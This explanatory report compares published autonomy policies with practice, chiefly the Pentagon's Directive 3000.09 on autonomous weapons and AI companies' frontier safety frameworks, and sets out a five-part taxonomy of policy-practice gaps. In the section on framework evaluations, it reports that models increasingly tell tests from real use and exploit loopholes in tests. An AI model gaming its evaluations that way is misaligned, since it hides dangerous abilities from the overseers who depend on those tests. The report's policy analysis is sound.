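# Measuring the gap between published autonomy policies and actual practice

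## Published policies, actual practice and five kinds of gap

A published policy is a public document in which a government or company says how it will develop, test or use a technology. Armed forces publish such policies for autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Companies that build the most capable AI models publish them for severe risks, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. In both fields the organisation that writes the rules usually also judges whether it has followed them, and it does much of the relevant work out of public view. An outsider who studies such a policy may find that the organisation kept its promise, that it published no evidence either way, or that the promise changed what it did. Readers often assume that a kept promise changed what the organisation did, or that missing evidence means the promise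 was broken.

### Weapons and the rules for them

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomous weapons. That policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. The definitions below come from the revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They depend on what the human operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

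After someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon system can select targets and engage them with no further action from an operator. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. Allen's example is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. In autonomous mode, it circles over a region for up to nine hours, and if it detects radio emissions that match its library of enemy radars, it flies into the source. The operator chooses the region and the type of target, but not the specific radar that the drone hits.

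A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft is semi-autonomous even though it steers itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent after that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if the two have the same components. The definition also depends on how the weapon "is intended" to work, so engineers cannot classify it by inspecting the hardware.

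Operator-supervised systems are autonomous systems that select their own targets but let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, links the categories of weapon to a popular shorthand in which the human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. American policy does not require a human in the loop, but the shorthand has caused trouble because many people believe it does.

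The directive is an internal order that binds every part of the department, from the armed services to the regional commands, and nobody else. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which means delivering the weapon to military units for operational use. The department can also rewrite the directive. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, attributed the 2023 revision to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has since ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

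A set of principles is different because it sets out aims but no procedure. The department's 2020 AI Ethical Principles include a promise to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", but it would be hard to identify when the department had broken it. Directive 3000.09 incorporates these principles, which makes them binding inside the department but no easier to check. The nearest equivalent between countries is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which has no legal force. The State Department issued it in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later.

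A treaty binds states to one another under international law, and no single government can amend it. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that decides by consensus. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and several others have consistently resisted calls to negotiate a treaty there. So the rules on these weapons that an outsider can compare with practice are mostly ones governments have written for themselves.

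### The four parts of a safety framework

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published a framework after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes most risk management in the industry as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

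Most frameworks have an if-then form: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the company will take certain steps. That form has four parts.

The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at the point where AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". An evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, meant to show whether a model has reached the threshold. Evaluations are currently the weak point of the design. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

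A safeguard is a measure that lowers the danger. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, while others protect the model from theft. A framework is only a plan for measuring things unless it also states a consequence, which is what the company must do once it has a result. The company might have to add safeguards before release, keep the model in-house or stop training.

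These parts contain many separate commitments, each a statement that an outsider can check on its own. Zhu counted 73 in Anthropic's first framework. They vary in strength from "must" to "may", and a company can hardly break one that uses "may". So the question of whether a company "follows its framework" rarely has one answer.

### Five links and five gaps

Directive 3000.09 and the companies' safety frameworks follow the same sequence of steps, and practice can differ from policy at any of them. First, a rule covers some activity. Someone then declares that the rule's trigger, the condition that brings a duty into force, has occurred, either because a weapon counts as autonomous or because a model has reached a threshold. Staff carry out a procedure, someone makes a decision, and people act on it. The organization may later revise the text. In a safety framework, some of the procedure comes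 before the trigger is declared, because the company has to run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold.

| Link | Gap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers an activity | Coverage gap | The policy does not apply to the activity that matters |
| Someone declares the trigger met | Trigger gap | The condition for a duty holds, or may hold, but nobody declares it |
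| Staff carry out the procedure | Procedure gap | Staff skip a required step, an official waives it, or it happens in name only |
| A decision and action follow | Conduct gap | What people do contradicts what the policy says |
| The authors revise the text | Revision gap | The text changes so that conduct no longer conflicts with it |

The five categories of gap were created for this comparison and are not an established taxonomy. No army or company uses them to report its own record.

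Suppose a rule says that "no drone may be fielded without review" by a board that can approve or refuse. There is a coverage gap if an army puts target-selecting software into service in a ground robot, because the rule applies only to drones and the software therefore needs no review. A trigger gap occurs if the army ships two hundred drones to a unit at the front and calls the shipment an extended trial. The unit flies them in combat for a year, but no official records them as fielded, so the duty to hold a review never begins.

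Suppose an official does record the fielding, but the board meets for twenty minutes, sees no test results and signs. This is a procedure gap even though the review took place on paper, as it would be if a minister had waived the review or the staff had forgotten it. Now suppose the board does its job, finds that the drone mistakes tractors for tanks, and refuses approval. If the army sends the drones out anyway, there is a conduct gap. Some months later, with the refused drones still flying, the ministry adds "except in urgent operations" to the rule. This is a revision gap, because the army's conduct fits the text again although nothing about the drones has changed.

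The boundaries between these gaps are rough. An army that fields a drone without review, for example, has both skipped a procedure and broken the rule. "Conduct gap" is most useful where people took the required steps and then defied the result, or where a rule forbids something outright and requires no steps. Not every revision is a gap, since a ministry may have good reasons to improve a rule that nobody was breaking.

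Several of these gaps involve no breach. An exemption is a class of cases to which a duty never applies, and a waiver is an official decision to lift a duty in one case where it would otherwise apply. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber weapons and mines, among other things, and allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the required senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. An organisation can comply with its policy while the policy affects very little of what it does, if it uses exemptions and waivers, is slow to declare that triggers have been met, and revises the text before it would be in breach.

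It is usually unclear which kind of gap a real dispute involves. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials look for autonomy in the drone or the missile and so miss the software behind it, which can merge sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike. Some lawmakers treat this as a coverage gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. But Bondar and Mande also point out that the existing definition concerns a function, selecting and engaging targets, and not a physical object. If they are right, the directive already covers software that performs the function without an operator, but officials are unwilling to classify it that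 way. That would be a trigger gap, which new wording alone would not close.

Another trigger gap arises because the definitions depend partly on intention. Some weapons can now run fully autonomously, but the services field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to the 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That classification may be proper if units use the weapon only on targets that an operator has picked, but outsiders cannot see whether they do.

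### Conformity and constraint

Conformity means that behaviour matches the text of a policy, for whatever reason. An army that holds a review for every drone conforms to the drone rule even if it would have held them without the rule.

A policy constrains an organisation if the organisation would have behaved differently without it. The drone rule constrains the army only if, without it, the army would have sent out a drone that it instead kept at home, or would have sent one out sooner, in another form or under other limits.

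A company can conform to a policy without being constrained by it, for example by promising not to release a kind of model that it had no plans to build. A policy can also constrain work that its text permits. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who then ran the capabilities and requirements division of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Allen replied that no such requirement existed, and that the directive expressly exempted the relevant uses from senior review. If Pelini's belief led the office to hold back, the directive constrained work that its text permitted, but his remark to the press is not enough to show whether that happened.

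Often the evidence does not even bear on whether practice conforms to policy. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system" (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department could have given that answer whether it reviewed every weapon carefully or reviewed none.

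### Decoupling

Sociologists have explained why an organisation might keep a policy and its practice apart for years without anyone planning a deception. In a 1977 paper, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, titles and procedures because outsiders expect them. This formal structure earns trust and legitimacy whether or not it helps with the work. Where it would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps the two separate. Inspections stay light, managers assume that staff are acting in good faith, and daily business follows other rules. This separation is called decoupling.

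Zhu compares decoupling with a rival explanation, structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, she argued, no single part can see how far the whole has strayed from its own standards. Under structural secrecy, a company describing changes to its framework should leave some out regardless of how they look, whereas under decoupling it should leave out the ones that look bad. In eight revisions by six companies, Zhu found that the companies' accounts left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, which fits decoupling better. Zhu calls such omissions "silent", which describes the public record, not the motive, since the people who write the summaries may simply favour the new parts.

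A military case shows how hard it is to establish decoupling from a single fact. The Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, a news report on findings by Congress's audit agency. An office that exists formally but is mostly unstaffed is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling. But a hiring freeze or a shortage of qualified people can also cause vacancies, and the figure doesn't show how much reviewing the three staff did or whether other offices took up the work. It does show that the office's existence is not proof of oversight.

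### Why the comparison is imperfect

The law requires armies to keep secrets, and an officer who reveals a classified test result may go to prison whether the result is flattering or damning. Companies keep secrets mainly for commercial reasons, since rivals can learn from a detailed account of how a model works or fails, but a company can publish one whenever it thinks doing so is worthwhile. A company's silence is therefore more of a choice than an army's, and somewhat better grounds for suspicion.

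Armies in democracies also answer to legislatures. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent defence acts require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and give reasons, to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. No legislature receives a comparable yearly account of the decisions AI companies make under their frameworks.

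Companies and the Pentagon can both rewrite their own rules. Until recently, companies did not have to explain their changes to anyone, but under a California law in force since January 2026, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The Pentagon sends its explanation of a change to its directive to congressional committees, and the public may never read it. Decisions about particular cases get more outside scrutiny at the Pentagon than at companies. A few dozen legislators may still have a report on a weapon the Pentagon declines to discuss, whereas possibly nobody outside a company has a report on a model it declines to discuss.

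## DoD Directive 3000.09 and the record of its weapon reviews

Directive 3000.09 works as a series of questions about a weapon, and the answers determine who has to approve it. The Department of Defense printed a flowchart with the January 2023 text to help staff through them. In simplified form, the questions are:

1. Does the directive cover this kind of system?
2. Is it an autonomous weapon system, as opposed to a semi-autonomous one?
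3. Does its intended use fall under an exemption from senior review?
4. Does an earlier approval already cover it?
5. Do three senior officials approve it before formal development, and three again before fielding?

The senior officials see only weapons for which the answer is yes to questions 1 and 2 and no to questions 3 and 4.

### From coverage to approval

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers manually, for instance by laser or wire. Manually steered missiles have little autonomy to regulate, but mines and some cyber weapons can act against a target that nobody chose. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence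 Agency, which has long flown armed drones.

Senior review begins at formal development, a defined stage that comes after early design work, so laboratory research and field experiments can go on for years without it. Tests and exercises do not count as fielding, but a prototype counts as fielded once troops have it for operational use, regardless of how it was purchased.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

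- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and that select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard, again only against materiel;
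- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

An exempt weapon must still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing rules. Purchasing guidance is also supposed to require staff to document the decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. If staff do this, the Pentagon has internal records of that decision for every exempt weapon since 2023.

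The military service that wants a weapon first decides whether it needs senior approval, and must submit it if it does. A working group with members from the policy, testing, legal and other offices can advise on that decision, but only when a service asks, so a service that is sure its weapon is exempt doesn't have to consult the group.

Where no exemption applies, all three officials at each stage must approve. The main things they have to verify are these:

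| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Equipment, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
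| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that staff can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

At the earlier stage, the officials must also check that the weapon will operate within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Much of this is a matter of degree. For example, "minimising" failures means reducing the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the officials decide what is acceptable.

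Any of the four officials involved in these approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the approval requirement for "urgent military need". The clause does not define urgency or set a time limit on a waiver. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause drops that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify.

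### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon the directive covers, exempt or not, must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the American government explained that the appropriate level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

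The human judgment that the directive requires need not concern each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. So the directive does not require a human in the loop, and it also does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

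In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive contains no such rule. The official may have been describing practice, which could be stricter than the policy, but that is hard to reconcile with some of the military's older weapons. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* describes an automatic mode on the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems in which an overwhelmed operator tells the computer to pick its own targets and fire.

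### Three invented weapons

Suppose the navy wants a rapid-fire gun for a destroyer. In automatic mode, the gun's radar finds incoming missiles and the gun shoots them down, while a sailor at a console can stop it. The gun is autonomous because it chooses which missile to hit. It is still exempt from the directive's senior review because it targets equipment, a sailor supervises it, and it defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave only seconds to react. Staff record the reasons for the exemption, and the navy tests and buys the gun through ordinary channels.

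In 2012, the same gun on an uncrewed ship would have needed senior review, because the exemption covered only crewed platforms and installations. Since 2023 it has been exempt, and on easier terms than the gun on the destroyer. The clause for uncrewed vessels requires only that the weapon be "defending" them and doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A tank also counts as a materiel target, even with people inside it.

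The army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. A soldier marks a 20-kilometre square on a map and tells the munition to look for any rocket launcher of a certain model. The munition is autonomous because the soldier has specified a type of target rather than a specific group of targets. No exemption applies, because the munition is lethal and is used for attack, not defence.

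Before formal development, the three officials must be satisfied that the munition will stay within its assigned area, that it will break off the attack or ask the soldier if it cannot, and that the army has allowed for the risk that it will mistake a farm lorry for a launcher. Before fielding, three officials need evidence that all this works and that troops know how to use the munition. If a war starts in the meantime, the deputy secretary could waive either review or both.

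The army could also avoid the reviews by changing how it intends to use the munition. If a soldier has to look at the video and tap a particular launcher before the munition dives, the munition is semi-autonomous and exempt, even if the software could have made the choice alone. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has chosen, so a capable weapon with a restrictive plan of use fits both definitions. In such cases, the exemption depends on the army's intention. If the army also means to offer an autonomous mode, the munition needs review. Otherwise, commanders must get approval before using it autonomously later.

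Finally, suppose the army had won approval for the autonomous version of the munition, for use against launchers in the desert. Two years later the contractor retrains the recognition software and adds radar trucks to the targets, and the army wants to use the new version near towns. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Moving from desert to towns would surely qualify, so the new version goes back through both reviews. The answer is less clear if the contractor only retrains the software to recognize launchers under a new camouflage net. The directive does not define "substantially", and the service again makes the first judgment. Software that changes every few weeks will require many such judgments, which outsiders do not see.

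### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This remains the clearest public statement about the reviews.

Officials became less forthcoming when the revised directive came out. At a briefing for campaign groups on 30 January 2023, someone asked whether any weapon had been through the review process under the 2012 rules. According to Human Rights Watch's notes, an unnamed official replied that the department was constantly discussing how weapons fell under the directive but could not comment on individual systems. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the process had started but was "not unclassified". The expert could have meant that officials were reviewing a weapon, or only that the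 new working group had begun to meet. In September a spokesperson again declined to comment, and did not answer when asked whether declining was official policy.

The Congressional Research Service's primer on lethal autonomous weapons has also become less definite about whether the United States has them. In May 2023 the service wrote that the United States "does not currently have" such weapons. By January 2025 it had changed this to "is not known to currently have", and in March 2026 it noted only that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed" them. A question for legislators in the primer also changed, from whether the country should "initiate or accelerate" development to whether it should "slow or accelerate" it.

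This may reflect more careful drafting rather than a new weapon. The primers also use "lethal autonomous weapon" only for systems with a human out of the loop, while the directive counts supervised systems as autonomous too. The flat denial of 2023 therefore never applied to guns like the one on the hypothetical destroyer. DefenseScoop reported that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that year that the department had been using autonomous weapon systems for decades, and named the Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun.

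### Why no review has come to light

The word "required" leaves the 2019 statement open to several explanations. No weapon may have qualified for review, officials may have classed every candidate as semi-autonomous or exempt, or the deputy secretary may have waived the reviews. Reviews may also have taken place in secret since then.

Quite possibly, no system had qualified for review. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced programmes, such as the Navy's uncrewed Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental and so had not reached the stage where review begins. This explanation becomes less plausible as more programmes move past the experimental stage.

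How weapons are classified could also explain the silence about reviews. The known autonomous systems, such as Phalanx, do the defensive work that the exemptions describe. Just Security cites the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself, as a weapon that is semi-autonomous only by policy. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to strike. Outsiders cannot check whether units follow this, so they cannot tell a proper classification from a trigger gap.

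Breaking Defense suggested waivers as another possibility, though none has come to light. The wording counts somewhat against this, since a review that was never required doesn't need a waiver. But a spokesperson could have used "required" to mean "required after accounting for waivers".

Secret reviews cannot explain the record before 2019 unless the spokesperson was wrong or misleading. They are a much more plausible explanation for the years since. The expert's remark in August 2023 suggests that some review was under way. The department's refusal to discuss particular weapons is what one would expect if it had approvals to hide, but also if it had decided to stop answering the question. The most likely explanation for the period up to 2019 is therefore a mixture of immature and exempt programmes, while the public evidence for the period after 2023 is too thin to choose between explanations.

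The Pentagon's own files should be able to settle it, because each explanation implies a different record.

| Explanation | Record that should exist |
|---|---|
| No weapon qualified | A list of programmes with autonomous functions, none of which both fell outside the exemptions and reached formal development |
| Officials classed the weapons as semi-autonomous or exempt | A written decision for each weapon, giving its intended use and the exemption that applies |
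| The deputy secretary waived the reviews | A request from one of the four officials and a signed waiver |
| Reviews took place in secret | Approvals from three officials at each stage completed, with the legal review |

The written exemption decisions would be the most useful of these, but the 2012 text did not require them, so older weapons may have none. They would also show only what officials decided. To check whether a decision was right, an investigator would have to compare it with the weapon's test plan, its training manual and how units used the weapon.

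The Pentagon could clear up most of the uncertainty without naming any weapons by publishing yearly counts of exemption decisions, reviews begun, approvals, refusals and waivers. These counts would distinguish, for example, a year with forty exemptions and no reviews from a year with three approvals and two refusals. Refusals alone would not prove that the directive constrains the department, since a weapon that fails a safety review might have failed ordinary testing too.

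### What Congress has asked to be told

Congress imposed its three reporting duties in successive defence acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer. The act for fiscal year 2024 required reporting on changes to the directive, the 2025 act on approvals and deployments, and the 2026 act on waivers. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which imposed the duty on waivers, also added provisions on legal reviews to the section that created the yearly report.

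With this information, the committees should be able to tell a waived review from a secret one. They would have a harder time identifying weapons that never reached review. As the primer describes them, none of the duties requires the Pentagon to report a decision that a weapon is semi-autonomous or exempt. That decision is the easiest way for a service to avoid senior review, because a service can begin treating a weapon as exempt on its own judgment, while a waiver needs the deputy secretary's approval. Legislators have focused more on the waiver, perhaps because it looks more like a loophole.

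The Senate's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Armed Services Committee finished in June, would go further. It would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a repository for incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require systems to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. NOTUS reported that the bill would make the Pentagon share details of its safety testing with Congress.

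If the review process became law, the department could no longer rewrite or cancel it by itself. A revision gap would then be less likely, since only Congress could change the law to match conduct. The repository would also add incident reports, which show what a weapon did. The present duties don't supply that evidence, since an approval shows only what officials expected of the weapon.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft bill goes beyond the directive by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safes that permit manual control. The invented loitering munition might not meet these requirements if it loses radio contact on its way to the box. Yet the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not specify what that judgment would look like, as NOTUS noted. The committee largely endorsed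 the Pentagon's turn to lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### The directive's status in December 2026

The January 2023 text appears to have still been in force at the start of December 2026. The White House had ordered an update on 5 June, due by 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come. Three months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's timetable for a new drone command without mentioning a revised directive.

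The evidence is weak, since an article about a new command need not discuss the rules for weapons. But the department cleared both earlier versions for public release, so it would probably have published a new one too. Missing the deadline does not cancel the old text, because the June order does not suspend it.

The short timetable worried some legislators. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether 90 days was enough time for analysis. He asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when NOTUS published its article about a week after the letter.

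Because the directive will be reviewed every year, anyone comparing a weapon with it will need to check which version was in force when officials made their decision. A weapon that skipped its review in 2025 may still comply with a 2027 version of the directive.

### The dispute over the text

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the 2023 revision with Harvard's human rights clinic. Some of its objections are about wording. The 2012 text often used "shall", which the revision replaced with "will". The unnamed official at the January briefing attributed this to the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall". The revision also deleted several references to "control". The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that the requirement for judgment remained.

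A more important change concerns testing. In 2012 the measures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas now they are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will. That phrase appears six times in the new text and never in the old. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail. It is also harder to violate, because the people who must be confident also decide how much confidence is sufficient.

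The new definition of "unintended engagement" mentions "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which weakens another of the group's complaints. The group quoted only the earlier part of the sentence when it argued that the definition covered force directed at the wrong target but not unintended harm around the right one.

Horowitz played down the revision as "not a major policy change". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise judged that it brought clarity more than substantial change. The old and new versions of the directive only partly support this view. The revision tightened some rules, such as those on modified weapons, area limits and written exemption decisions. But it also extended the exemptions to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and to networked defences supervised from elsewhere. Breaking Defense took the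 second extension to mean that such a weapon could keep firing after the network failed, with nobody on site to stop it.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they could not choose new targets after losing contact with the operator. The 2023 version no longer states this rule. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and need review unless exempt. If a weapon did so by accident, the general rules on testing and failure would apply.

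Human Rights Watch criticizes the directive for prohibiting nothing, and Horowitz agrees that it prohibits nothing. The group wants bans on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, the Pentagon may build either kind if the senior officials approve or if the deputy secretary waives their review. Horowitz has argued that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. In 2026 he told NOTUS that this made him less concerned about the coming update, though he also saw a chance for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

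That argument partly answers the fear of reckless buying, because an army does not want weapons that hit its own troops. It is a weaker answer to the objection to weapons that target people, since such a weapon could be perfectly reliable. It also complicates measuring the directive's effect, because the reviews may change little if the services would reject unreliable weapons anyway.

Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from each use. They want American forces to start experimenting now, in their own exercises. But they also want the directive to cover more. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", whether in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

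This would bring targeting software plainly within the rules, but the word "capable" might cover more than intended. Today, a drone that could choose its own target is semi-autonomous if a unit uses it only on targets a soldier has picked. If capability alone made it autonomous, it would need senior approval unless another exemption applied. The paper also says the directive would then reach any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include software that only sorts images for an analyst. Three senior officials could not examine every update to every such program, so the Pentagon would need new exemptions, and the dispute would then be about those exemptions.

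Just Security proposes a narrower change. It asks the department to specify how tightly bound a "specific target group" has to be, because the current text does not settle cases like the following. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm attacks them one by one, it may still be attacking the group that the commander selected, in which case it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But it may also have begun to select targets itself, which would mean the army has used an autonomous weapon without the required approval.

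## How the United States buys, tests and fields autonomous weapons

Whether the Pentagon followed its directive in a particular case depends on what the buyer asked for, how testers evaluated the weapon and how troops use it. The review files are secret, but buying, testing and delivering a weapon leave other records, some of them public. These records serve other purposes, such as controlling costs, and each covers only part of what an outsider would want to know.

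| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation, a call for offers | Whether the buyer asked for an autonomous mode, a way to abort or proof of testing | Classified requirements and later changes |
| Budget line | How much a programme gets, and when it moves from research to purchase | How the weapon picks its targets |
| Contract | The supplier, price and date, and sometimes testing duties | Most technical terms |
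| Test office report | Whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions | Classified results, and weapons the office does not oversee |
| Audit | Whether an office had the staff and procedures to do its job | Usually, how any one weapon behaves |
| Report of delivery or combat use | That troops have the weapon | Which mode they use, and who approved it |

None of these records contains a senior approval or a written exemption, so they are mainly useful for dating events. For example, if a news report shows that troops are using an autonomous weapon, officials should by then have approved it, exempted it or waived the review.

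### Turning principles into requirements

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that states can use procurement to put their promises about military AI into practice. For example, many states have promised that their military AI will be reliable, but that promise has little effect until a buyer specifies an acceptable error rate, how to test for it and what the supplier must do if the product fails. The buyer also makes decisions during procurement that are hard to change later, such as how an operator supervises the software.

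Goussac and Boulanin studied the United States, Britain and Ukraine through public documents, a closed workshop and interviews with officials and other experts. All three countries are trying to buy military AI faster. The researchers conclude that how states carry out their commitments in the process "remains difficult to establish". It is telling that even researchers who could question officials did not get a clear answer, though this is a lack of evidence and does not show that any state broke its commitments.

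Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and the twenty documents that staff may need to consult when using it. They invented a programme to buy AI that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator, and, for comparison, a programme to buy a flight planner that runs on conventional software. They took both through the planning stage on paper and checked whether the documents included instructions for staff on data, testing, cybersecurity, upkeep after delivery and human oversight.

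For each of these concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting AI, the guidance was explicit only on testing and partial on the other four concerns. The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the problem is with AI rather than software purchasing as a whole.

The Pentagon has AI rules on most of these matters, but many are in supplementary documents, some only advisory, and the pathway's core instruction does not build them into the plans a programme office must write or the reviews it must pass. Even the good rating for testing depends on separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, and a team that never looked it up might test the targeting AI as if it were ordinary software. The core instruction also has no fixed step for checking, before development begins, that the design allows meaningful human oversight.

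The rules also do not specify how far a model's performance must drift before the office has to retrain or reapprove it, so staff may treat a retrained model as a routine software update. Unless someone measures the change, nobody is likely to ask whether it was substantial enough to need new senior approvals under Directive 3000.09, and the office could skip approvals that the directive requires.

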